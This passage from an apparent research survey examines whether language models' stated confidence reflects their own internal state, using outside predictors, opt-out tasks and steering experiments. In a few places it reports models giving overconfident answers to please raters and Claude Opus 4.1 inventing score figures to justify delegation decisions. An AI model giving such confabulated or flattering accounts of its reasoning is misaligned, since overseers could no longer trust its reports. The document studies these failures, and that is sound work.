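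The result is a useful warning about questions with false premises, because a model that accepts the premise may have nothing in its training that contradicts the details it invents. The result is only weak evidence that models are more certain of wrong answers than right ones on ordinary questions. No model in the atlas had an overall AUROC meaningfully below 0.5, but the atlas leaves out three of the four families (OLMo, Llama and Mistral), so it can't settle the question for them.

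### Why the reports go wrong

One common explanation is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce replies that the second one scores highly. If raters prefer confident replies to hesitant ones when they can't check the facts, this training will raise the model's certainty on right and wrong answers alike.

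Mason and Anand give a formal version of this argument. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. A rater without the time to check will reward a fluent answer equally whether or not the study exists. Training then changes the model in the same way in both cases, so it can't teach the model to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't.

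The proof covers only answers that nobody checks. Developers who have an answer key can reward accurate certainty directly, as Park and colleagues did. The proof also doesn't imply that stated certainty should be higher when accuracy is lower. Mason and Anand did not test human-feedback training, but they say, without giving figures, that this reversal also appears in base models, which have not yet had instruction training. That counts against human-feedback training as the main cause. Cacioli also cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that, after human-feedback training, models' stated certainty can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high.

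The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* contrasts two explanations for a model's confident errors. Either the model doesn't recognise that its answer is wrong, or it does in some sense and training has taught it to please people anyway. Both explanations predict the same stated certainty, so to tell them apart, a tester needs to compare versions of the model from before and after that training, or look for signs of doubt inside the model.

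Models may also copy the numbers people typically give. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the models gave multiples of five, mostly above 80, whether they were right or not. The typical score was 90 for Llama 3.1-70B and 100 for GPT-3.5. Few people would say they are 35% sure of an answer they have just given, so a model that had only learned to imitate such statements would produce similar numbers. But Dai and Wang's results show that a copied preference for certain numbers doesn't by itself make the reports uninformative.

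A training experiment shows how easily a model can learn the flat pattern. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and converted the number of right answers into a target certainty between 5% and 95%. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli trained the model only on questions where its most frequent answer was right. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the model learned to state high certainty regardless of the question. Its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli trained it on all 2,000 questions instead, the AUROC was 0.774. With the same targets shuffled among the questions, it was 0.501, so practice at giving percentages did not by itself produce the improvement.

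This was ordinary training on examples, without human raters, but preference training could have a similar effect if it rarely rewarded low numbers. The success came from a revised plan, adopted after the registered version had failed. The revised training also left the model stating either 5% or 95% on almost every question and lowered its accuracy on the new questions from 57.2% to 49.7%.

### Estimates that don't fall after a poor performance

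An agent might also fail to learn from how its own attempts went. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on football predictions, Oscar predictions, a drawing game like Pictionary, trivia and questions about university life. On football, ChatGPT-3.5 predicted 66.4% of games correctly and estimated its accuracy at 67.1%, while Google's Bard predicted 56.7% correctly and estimated 65.7%. People predicted 60.6% correctly and estimated 58.7%. Across the five studies, the chatbots' certainty was about as accurate as people's or slightly more accurate.

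Only the people, not the chatbots, seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a release about the study. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* gives the most extreme case, from the drawing game. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4.

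An estimate like that can't have drawn on how the game went. Cash and colleagues offer a possible reason. People judge their answers from the task, the circumstances, and the experience of answering, such as how easily a fact came to mind. Cash and colleagues presume that chatbots lack that experience and have to rely on the other two, which would limit them to something like question cues. But an overall estimate differs from certainty about a single answer. An agent could badly overestimate its total and still state more certainty on the answers it got right, so a tester should score the two separately.

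### What a failure leaves open

When an agent's certainty reports fail testing, people should stop relying on them. Gemma 3 4B's stated certainty, for example, barely helps people decide which of its trivia answers to check. The model may still contain information about which answers are right.

Cacioli looked for such information with probes of the model's internal activity, like those Martorell trained for affective states. Cacioli trained the probes on one set of trivia questions to predict whether Gemma 3 4B's answer was right, then tested them on the 1,000 questions for which stated certainty had an AUROC of 0.554. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on which part of the model they read. A simpler measure, how spread out the model's probabilities were for the first word of its reply, reached 0.701. An earlier study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight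 Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found probe scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated certainty was near chance.

The medical study found the same contrast with token probabilities. The models' stated certainty was high for both right and wrong answers, but in every model, token probabilities were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers. When an answer was wrong, the model had often spread its probability over several options.

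Cacioli calls this a readout failure, meaning that the model has the information but leaves it out of its report. This is plausible, but a probe is trained on the answer key and will use any signal that helps it predict correctness. The model's internal activity also reflects the question, including how obscure or difficult it is, so a probe could score well by picking up the same cues as agent E. Similarly, Mason and Anand found that the spread of the models' word probabilities tended to be high on the same prompts in all four models. They take this as a sign that the measure depends more on the prompt than on the particular model.

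Training the model to report better doesn't settle this either. Gemma 3 4B's improvement to 0.774 shows that its stated certainty can carry more information than before. But on most of the training questions the model was either always right or never right, and Cacioli acknowledges that it may have learned to recognise surface features of the two kinds of question.

If the internal signal does concern the model's own state, the model's uninformative reports are a particularly clear case of mimicry, because the model would have a state that indicates how likely it is to be right but would output "95%" for reasons unrelated to that state.

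| Pattern in the data | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The same high number on nearly every answer | Few examples of low certainty in training; copied habits about numbers; an unsuitable request | Try another scale or a keep-or-withdraw choice, and compare the result with token probabilities |
| Certainty too high, but still higher when right | Raters who prefer confident replies; certainty that responds too little to difficulty | Test easier and harder questions separately, and see whether an adjustment based on past answers holds on new ones |
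| Good overall AUROC, with one subject at chance | Plausible reasoning that leads to wrong answers in that subject; too few errors to tell | Add questions in that subject until there are at least 35 errors |
| More certainty when wrong | False premises in the questions; correct refusals that count as errors; mistakes in the answer key | Compare right replies with wrong ones, and repeat the test on ordinary questions |
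| Overall estimate stays high after a poor performance | A general expectation that ignores the attempts just made | Tell the agent which answers were wrong and ask again, and score its certainty on single answers separately |
| Uninformative reports alongside an informative probe | A report that leaves out an internal signal; a probe that reads question difficulty | See whether a predictor with only the question does as well as the probe, then change the internal signal and see whether the report changes |

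## Comparing the agent with outside predictors

Comparing questions that look equally hard would expose agent E, but a tester who sorts questions by hand may miss some of the cues that a real agent uses. A more thorough check uses an *outside predictor*, which is another model or a statistical rule that forecasts whether the agent will be right without access to the agent's internal states. If its forecasts are as good as the agent's stated certainty, the agent's reports need not rest on an own-state signal.

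That doesn't prove that the agent has no such signal. A nurse with a thermometer may judge a patient's fever as well as the patient does, but the patient still feels it. An agent that beats the outsider may also lack the signal, since it might win only because it is better at judging questions in general. Testers therefore often take two models and have each predict both its own successes and the other's. A model that is only the better judge should have about the same advantage on both sets of answers, whereas an own-state signal should give it a larger advantage on its own answers.

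### What the outsider gets to see

An outside predictor that sees only the question must rely on cues in the question and whatever it knows about the agent's record. If it also sees the answer, it can check the answer against its own knowledge. Showing it the answer is fair when the agent states its certainty after answering, because the agent can check its answer too.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders forecast a model's success better when they saw its full reply than when they saw only the option it chose. Part of the extra information was in the wording, as when a model writes "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". If the agent's uncertainty affected its wording, an outsider that reads the wording is indirectly using the agent's signal about its own state. If the agent then predicts its success only as well as this outsider does,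 the tie shows that the signal is publicly visible, not that it is absent.

### Two models forecasting each other

Xiao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answer MMLU exam questions in free text, and had another model mark the replies using the answer key. They then trained copies of both models on about 10,000 marked examples to forecast whether one of the two original models would be right. They took each forecast from the probability the trained copy gave to the word "yes", and tested the copies on about 3,500 other questions. One version of the forecaster saw only the question, and the other also saw the reply.

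| Whose answers | Forecaster | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen's | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama's | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama's | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the reply was visible, Qwen predicted Llama's successes much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama. A model that knows the right answer can check whether the reply matches it, and this helped more than having written the reply.

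Knowing the answer to a question helps a predictor less when it can't see the reply. Xiao and colleagues report that, without the reply, Qwen's forecasts for Llama were correct 78.2% of the time and Llama's own 77.6%. These percentages are not very informative, because forecasting "right" for every question would have scored about 78%. The AUROCs are more useful. Qwen's was higher than Llama's by 0.031 on Qwen's answers and by 0.006 on Llama's, as we would expect if each model had a signal from its own state. But the difference is small, the scores come without confidence intervals, and the pattern reverses when the reply is shown, with Qwen ahead by 0.054 on its own answers and 0.087 on Llama's.

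Training might also have hidden some self-knowledge, because a copy of Llama trained to forecast is no longer quite the model whose answers it forecasts. Xiao and colleagues therefore had five smaller models forecast their own and each other's successes without training them to do so. The average AUROC across the five was 0.685 when a model forecast its own successes and 0.694 when it forecast another's. Qwen3-8B was the best forecaster for all five models, including itself, though it did worst on its own answers.

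A model can predict its own correctness better when it trains on other models' records as well as its own. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.835 on its own answers after training on its own record, and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, including its own. The version trained on eight models also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness better than a version trained on Phi-3-mini's record did (0.876 against 0.853), even though Phi-3-mini was not one of the eight. Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that carries over between models and doesn't depend on introspection.

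These results seriously weaken the case for inferring self-knowledge from a high AUROC alone, since outside predictors can score just as high. They are weaker evidence that models have no signal at all about their own state, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

### Why agreement hides a signal

Suppose two models, X and Y, answer the same 200 questions. On 160 questions they are both right or both wrong, and on the other 40 only one is right. Someone who knows nothing about X could predict its results with the rule "X is right exactly when Y is right". The rule would be correct on the first 160 questions, or 80%, and wrong on the other 40.

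Now suppose X has its own signal, which correctly predicts 130 of the 160 shared results and 30 of the 40 others. That is also 160 out of 200, so the signal and the rule are both 80% accurate. A tester who saw only the totals would conclude that X's signal contains no information about X that an outsider couldn't get from Y. But on the 40 questions where the models differ, X's signal is right 75% of the time.

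A real outside predictor doesn't know whether Y was right, but if it is built on Y, it may contain information that tracks Y's chances of being right. That information would help it forecast X whenever the two models succeed or fail together. Testers can look for what the predictor misses by scoring the forecasts only on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Kadavath and colleagues used questions of this kind to compare their two models' P(IK) values.

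The subset is better for detecting a signal than for measuring its value. The tester chose questions that the rule gets wrong, so the rule scores zero, and even tossing a coin would beat it by getting about 20 of the 40 right. We should therefore check whether X's signal does better than chance on the subset, as well as better than the outsider.

### The premium gap

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) applied this idea to the internal activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). The models answered questions from three factual datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two math datasets (MATH and GSM1K).

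To predict whether one model, such as Llama, would answer questions correctly, Ashuach and colleagues first marked its answers. They then gave the same questions to Llama, Gemma and Qwen and recorded each model's hidden states, the numbers that make up its internal activity, at the last word of the question and at every fifth layer (a layer is one stage of the model's processing). They trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states to predict whether Llama would be right. The classifier trained on Llama's states might pick up an own-state signal, while those trained on Gemma's or Qwen's states can use only another model's representation of the question. A fourth classifier used the states of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers without answering anything.

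The *premium gap* is the AUROC of the classifier that reads the model's states minus that of the best outside classifier. A positive gap suggests that the model's states contain information about its chances of success that the outside classifiers do not capture.

Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own classifier had no general advantage over outside ones on the full sets of questions. Gemma's own classifier had a small advantage on the factual sets, but Gemma's states were also good at forecasting the other models' results, so those states may just represent questions well. The models' results agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, which is enough agreement to hide a modest signal.

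The researchers then scored the same classifiers on only the disagreement subsets, without retraining them. A classifier trained only on disagreements could learn to spot when the other model would succeed and forecast the opposite. On the factual sets, the model's own classifier now beat the best outside predictor in all nine combinations of model and set, but it still had no advantage on the mathematics problems.

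Ashuach and colleagues put the factual gap at about 5% of the distance between the best outside classifier's score and a perfect score. The gap in AUROC itself was smaller. When they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the comparison, the gaps on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were between 0.015 and 0.034 and were statistically significant for all four models. On Mintaka, only Llama's gap was significant.

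We can calculate the scores from these figures. On TriviaQA's disagreement questions, Gemma's gap was 0.034, or 6.8% of the room for improvement. The best outside classifier must therefore have scored about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own about 0.53. On the full set, the outside classifier scored about 0.73 and Gemma's own about 0.75. For Llama on TriviaQA's disagreement questions, the outside classifier scored about 0.49 and Llama's own about 0.50. That gap means little, since Llama's own classifier did no better than chance. The outside classifier may have been slightly worse because it relied on signs of the other model's success, which point the wrong way on every question in the subset.

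These scores are averages over layers. The gap was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, and mostly grew after that. At the best layer, Llama's own classifier scores about 0.53 on the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues think the pattern fits a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact from memory, like the signal in the example of the two equally obscure botanists.

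Mathematics problems may differ because their difficulty lies mostly in the problem itself, where every model can detect it. On GSM1K, the outside classifiers were usually better than the model's own, although the disagreement subsets had only about 140 to 220 questions each. The result also applies only to forecasts made before the model starts working. A long solution may go wrong because of a slip halfway through, which is not reflected in the hidden states at the end of the question. An agent that states its certainty after solving the problem could have noticed the slip.

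Even on factual questions, much of the information the classifiers used was simple. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained classifiers on the model's hidden states for this list. These classifiers kept 75% of the original advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 54% on Mintaka. Anyone can see whether a name is familiar, though how familiar it is to a particular model depends partly on that model's training.

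### A signal the report may not use

Neither study shows where *stated* certainty comes from. Xiao and colleagues mostly trained models to make forecasts and read the forecasts from word probabilities, and Ashuach and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states. A signal found in these ways may still be missing from the agent's reports. Cacioli calls this a readout failure.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* used three measures together to predict whether answers were right: a stated number, a stated confidence class, and token-probability confidence adjusted to match past accuracy. The token probabilities accounted for 42% to 87% of the variation that the three measures explained, while the two stated measures typically contributed about 2% on their own. The token probabilities therefore contained nearly all the information about correctness that was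 in the models' reports, as well as information that the reports lacked.

Conversely, the lack of a premium gap doesn't show that an agent's stated certainty contains only question cues. The classifiers that Ashuach and colleagues used read a model's state before it starts its answer, but stated certainty usually comes later and could draw on signals that arise while the model is answering. To find out whether it does, testers have to compare the outside predictor with the stated certainty itself.

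### A model is most similar to itself

Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models could, and took this as evidence of introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation. Two models that learned from different text will assign different probabilities to the same sentence. A model's answers will therefore fit its own behaviour best because no other model resembles it as closely, even if it never uses information about its own state.

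Song, Mahowald and Hu tested this with 21 open models that had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured each model's preference by calculating how much more probable it found one sentence than the other, and separately by asking it which sentence was better English. They then checked how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model, adjusting for how similar each pair of models was.

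Some of the models were trained in the same way from different random starting points. If models had access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a model trained in the same way. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such effect. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment, in which the models chose the likelier next word, gave the same result, including on random strings of words where no answer was correct. The models did well on the grammar questions and on real text, so an inability to follow the questions does not explain the result.

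This experiment tested whether models' answers about language reflect their own word probabilities. The experimenters did not ask the models how likely they were to be right. Comparing a model with an outside predictor can also help test stated certainty, but testers have to choose a predictor that suits their question. If an agent registers how well it remembers a fact, a near-twin that learned from the same text will remember the fact about equally well, so the twin's sense of its own memory will also predict the agent's success. If the twin predicted that success as well as the agent did, the result would count against the agent having privileged access to its own state, but not against its certainty being based on that state. To find out whether the agent uses more than cues in the question, testers need outside predictors that understand questions well but learned from different text.

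### Taking "you" out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar's twelve models were poor at predicting their own behaviour from a description of the situation. When Blandfort and Pawar also gave them the exact questions from each evaluation, the correlation between predicted and measured rates rose to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when the models answered the same request about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, and 0.35 when Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behaviour from what the *other* models had said about themselves. Each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

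One of the nine evaluations is close to our topic because it covered how well the models did in different exam subjects. A model's own predictions correlated with its results at 0.43, while the average results of the other models correlated with its results at 0.83. Self-knowledge could add little here, because the models did well and badly in nearly the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. A tester should therefore check how far an agent's results differ from those of other agents before concluding that it knows nothing about itself.

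Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether a model's predictions add anything once we know how the other models behaved. Predictions from a description added nothing detectable, but predictions made when the model could see the exact questions added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). They caution that this isn't enough to show self-knowledge, because a model may notice something about a question that the other models' average doesn't reflect, and this could help it predict any model's behavior.

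These predictions covered many cases at once, but both controls are easy to apply to single answers. A tester can ask the agent how likely "a capable AI system" is to get the question right, and ask other agents how certain they are of their own answers. If these numbers predict the agent's success as well as its own stated certainty does, the result shows nothing specific to the agent.

### Stated certainty with difficulty held constant

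*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the report itself. The paper is mainly about a method that improves a model's confidence estimates by looking up how often the model was right on similar past tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on nine sets of tasks, including exam questions, programming and multi-step agent tasks. To check whether the method only measured how hard questions are, they counted how many of the other three models got each question right, then computed the AUROC using only pairs of questions with the same count.

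Agent E would score about 0.5 on such a test if its sense of difficulty matched the other models' results. The lookup method scored 0.79, and the models' plain stated certainty scored about 0.74. Without the control, stated certainty averaged about 0.76 over the same models and tasks. So shared difficulty seems to explain only a small part of how well these models' stated certainty tracked success.

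This is the best evidence so far that stated certainty reflects more than a general sense of difficulty, but other explanations are possible. A count of three models can take only four values, so questions with the same count may still differ in difficulty. The models had also seen their finished work before they stated their certainty, so some of the 0.74 could come from spotting mistakes that any careful reader would find.

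Outsiders can also study the record of an agent's failures. When Zhang and colleagues ran the lookup method on another model's record of the same tasks, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six sets. They conclude that models find the same problems hard but differ in their individual patterns of failure. An outsider without the agent's record is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to access to internal states.

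Other models' results are a better control here than people's ratings of difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how many of eight language models failed each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems. The number of failures correlated only moderately with human-derived difficulty labels (rank correlations of 0.35 on one set and 0.54 on the other).

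Even so, controlling for difficulty can remove too much. Bao and colleagues reworded each problem seven times and measured how often a model changed its answer. Models changed their answers more on problems that *other* models failed, even among problems they got right themselves (the average correlation was 0.49). A model's instability is part of its own behaviour, but it largely overlaps with how hard the problem is for models in general. An agent may therefore be unsure because its own reasoning is unstable, yet the comparison will attribute the overlap to an outside forecast based on difficulty. This makes whatever stated certainty adds to that forecast a conservative estimate of what the agent draws from its own state.

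### Does the report add anything?

These controls suggest a way to test any agent whose answers can be marked. The tester first forecasts the agent's successes from the outside, then checks whether the agent's stated certainty improves the forecast. Suppose an outside predictor gives agent G an 80% chance of being right on each of 200 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 200, and both forecasts turn out to be accurate. G says "sure" or "unsure" after each answer.

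| Outside forecast | G says | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | sure | 130 | 117 (90%) |
| 80% | unsure | 70 | 43 (61%) |
| 40% | sure | 60 | 39 (65%) |
| 40% | unsure | 140 | 41 (29%) |

The outside forecast alone has an AUROC of 0.71. Adding G's remark, and giving each of the four rows its own probability, raises the AUROC to 0.79. G's remark also separates right answers from wrong ones among questions with the same forecast, with an AUROC of 0.70 in the 80% group and 0.66 in the 40% group.

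With percentages in place of two labels, a tester can use logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × F + c × S

Here p is the chance that the agent is right, F is the outside forecast and S is the agent's stated certainty. The tester fits the equation once without S and once with it, then compares the two versions on new questions. If c is clearly positive and adding S improves the forecasts, the agent's report contains information that the outside predictor missed.

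Stated certainty can have a good AUROC by itself and still add little to an outside predictor. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compares stated certainty with a score calculated from a model's reasoning. For Gemini on medical questions, stated certainty had an AUROC of 0.751, but adding it to the score raised the score's AUROC by only 0.002. For Claude on a set of difficult exam questions, the increase was 0.112.

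A full test could run as follows:

1. Choose at least two other models that are about as capable as the agent but come from different developers. Have them answer the same questions, and record which ones they get right.
2. Give each of them the question and the agent's answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. Run this once with only the final answer and once with the whole reply.
3. Train one outsider on the agent's marked answers to earlier questions, so that it knows the agent's usual strengths and weaknesses.
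4. Combine all these forecasts into one, using half of the questions. Do this before looking at the agent's stated certainty.
5. On the same half, fit the equation with and without stated certainty. On the other half, compare the AUROC and Brier score of the two versions, with a bootstrap interval for the difference.
6. Repeat the comparison on the questions where the agent and another model had different results. If they agree on 80% of questions, 1,000 questions will give about 200 of these.
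7. Use the agent's stated certainty to forecast the *other* models' successes too. A report about the agent's own state should improve the forecasts for the agent more than those for the others.

If stated certainty adds nothing to the outsiders' predictions, the tester should check whether the outsiders were very similar to the agent, or could detect its hesitation from the wording of the reply, before treating the result as evidence against a signal from the agent's own state. If it does add something, the simplest remaining explanation is that the outsiders were poor forecasters. The tester can check this by adding a stronger model to the group and repeating the test to see whether the agent's advantage remains. Even if it does, the test wouldn't show which internal state the report depends on. To find that out, the tester would need to change the state and see whether the report changes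 with it.

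## Checking the report against choices and internal states

An agent that is unsure of an answer can say so, or it can act on its doubt by skipping the question or leaving it to someone else. Such choices are a useful check on stated certainty because the agent can make them without any of the phrases people use to express certainty. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check more directly by changing the state a report seems to depend on and seeing whether the report changes too.

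### Opt-out tests with animals

Psychologists learned to test certainty through choices because animals can't say how certain they are. In 2001, Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them either take a memory test on it or decline. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining always earned an ordinary food pellet. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test, and they did worse on those than on the tests they had chosen. They must therefore have tended to decline tests they would have failed.

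Experimenters often use waiting to gauge a rodent's confidence. In the version that inspired *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, an animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. A correct choice is rewarded after a variable delay. The animal can wait or leave to begin a new trial, and waiting is worthwhile only if it probably chose correctly.

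A well-known objection to these tests is that an animal could pass them without monitoring itself. A nearly even mixture of odours is hard to judge, so it leads to fewer rewards, and the animal could learn to leave after such mixtures just as it learns to avoid anything unrewarding. It would then be like agent E, which stated less certainty whenever a question looked hard.

One answer is to compare equally hard trials. In 2009, Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting, and on some trials offered them a small but certain reward for not answering. With equally difficult dots, the monkeys were more accurate when they had turned down the certain reward than when it wasn't offered, so the difficulty of the display can't explain the difference. But an animal might still rely on something like its own hesitation, which an onlooker could also see,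 so these tests have the same problem with outside predictors as tests of stated certainty.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman adapted the opt-out test for language models. A model first answers several hundred questions alone to establish which ones it gets right. In the game, the prompt begins with 50 other questions, the model's earlier answers to them, and a note of whether a teammate got each one right. The model then receives new questions and answers each one or hands it to the teammate. It is told to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

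Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 50, while its teammate has a 40% chance on every question. Either of them alone would average 40 right answers. If the agent answers the first 50 and hands over the rest, the team averages 55. To divide the questions this way, the agent needs some sense of which ones it is likely to get right, and knowing its overall score wouldn't give it that.

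That sense could still come from how the questions look, so Ackerman statistically controlled for the topic or field, the type of answer required, human difficulty ratings for the science questions, question length, and the proportion of characters that weren't letters. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what share of college-educated people would get each question right, to control for a sense of difficulty copied from humans.

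After these controls, many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they had got right when working alone. The correlation was never above 0.3, so earlier correctness accounted for at most 9% of the remaining variation in a model's choices. Ackerman also measured how evenly each model had spread its probability over the answer options when working alone. This measure is more sensitive because a model can be undecided about an answer that happens to be right, and handing that question over would be sensible. The best correlation with this measure was nearly 0.5, which accounts for about 25% of the remaining variation.

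The evidence is "limited", as the paper's title puts it, partly because few models succeeded on all four question sets. Cues in the questions also often predicted the models' choices at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did. Models sometimes used these cues backwards. For example, several handed over more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose well enough for the team to outscore its better partner, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

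Some of this weakness may have causes other than poor self-knowledge. Several models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. When models answered instead of delegating, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given alone, so their uncertainty in the game may also have differed from what Ackerman had measured. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, and newer models tended to do better than older ones, so current models may well do better still.

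Models might also be able to play the game without any monitoring. In the main version, the model outputs either an answer or a letter that means "delegate". It could output an answer simply because that answer is a more probable next word than the delegation letter. Ackerman therefore tested some models on a version in which they first output only the decision and answered afterwards. The effect was smaller, but the models generally still showed it.

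Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were of getting each question right, which lets us compare their stated certainty with their choices in the game. In most cases, the ratings followed the question cues more closely than the choices did, and followed the models' own token probabilities less closely. The models therefore seem to rely more on a copied sense of difficulty when they state their certainty in words than when they make a decision. However, they gave these ratings before answering, and a rating given afterwards can draw on more information.

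Explanations of the choices were even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave reasons when the prompt didn't limit it to a single letter. It had no record of how many of the first 50 questions it had got right, but in one explanation it put its score at 22% and delegated, and in another it said 64% and answered. Ackerman suspects that the model chose the figure to fit the decision, or the decision to fit the figure. Either way, the explanation isn't an account of a real internal signal.

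### Tracing a certainty report through a model

Choices show that a model's uncertainty can affect what it does, but not where its reports of certainty come from. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the source of these reports inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing a labelled class.

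The researchers wanted to know when the model works out its rating. The model processes text from left to right, so at the line break after the answer, it hasn't yet reached the request for a rating. If the certainty behind the rating is already present there, the model must have formed it without being asked. Otherwise, it must construct the rating when asked, by going back to the question and the answer.

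Kumaran and colleagues tested this by interfering with the model's internal activity at particular layers and positions in the text.

**Steering** means adding a pattern to this activity. To find a pattern associated with high certainty, the researchers averaged the activity over trials on which the model had stated high certainty and subtracted the average over trials with low certainty. Adding this pattern at the line break raised the model's ratings, and adding its opposite lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon just before the rating, but mainly in layers 30 to 35, as we would expect if the information moves from the line break to the colon. It had no effect at the position immediately after the line break.

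**Patching** means damaging the model's activity and then restoring a small part of it. Researchers replaced the internal representation of the answer with an average from 100 other trials, and the model's rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activity at one position in one layer. Restoring it at the line break brought back part of the original rating, while restoring it one position later brought back almost none of it.

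In a related experiment, the researchers transplanted the model's activity at the line break from one trial into another. Activity from a low-certainty trial lowered the rating on a high-certainty trial, and the reverse transplant raised the rating on a low-certainty trial. Transplants between two trials with the same certainty disturbed the model somewhat but did not produce these shifts. The activity at the line break therefore probably carries more than the content of the answer.

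**Attention blocking** cuts the links a model uses to draw information from earlier text. The most informative results came from a very short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. When Kumaran and colleagues cut the links from the final colon back to the question and answer, the rating changed about 10% of the time, no more than when they cut an unimportant link. When they cut the link from the colon to the line break, it changed up to 21% of the time. Cutting the links from the line break back to the answer changed the rating about 20% of the time, and this effect appeared in earlier layers.

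The simplest explanation is that the model assesses the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked for a rating. This explanation is incomplete, since most ratings didn't change after the cut. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no noticeable effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more words and symbols in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main route but not the only one. They found similar evidence in a smaller Qwen model and, with some exceptions, in a model that reasons before it answers.

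These experiments show that a model's internal state affects its report, which a correlation with accuracy cannot show. If a model hedged only out of habit, copying its activity from one trial into another wouldn't transfer the certainty. The experiments also show why training classifiers on hidden states isn't enough, since Kumaran and colleagues could read the model's certainty from several positions where steering had no effect.

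However, agent E could pass a test like this. Some internal state in E must register that a question looks hard, and altering that state would alter E's stated certainty. In Gemma's case, two results suggest that the rating depends on more than how the question looks. The rating collapsed when the researchers removed the answer and left the question in place, and steering just before the answer had no effect. The stored state therefore seems to be an assessment of the answer. But the model received its answer as text in the prompt, and it would presumably assess the same text the same way if someone else had written it. The experiments show that the report depends on something inside the model, but not that the model has more information about its chances of being right than a capable outsider who reads the answer.

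The stored assessment also reflects more than the model's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings were slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average probability of the answer's words, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

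### Steering a choice

A second study from the same laboratory, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tests how steering affects a model's choice to answer or decline. Gemma 3 27B received factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. Without steering, the model declined 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

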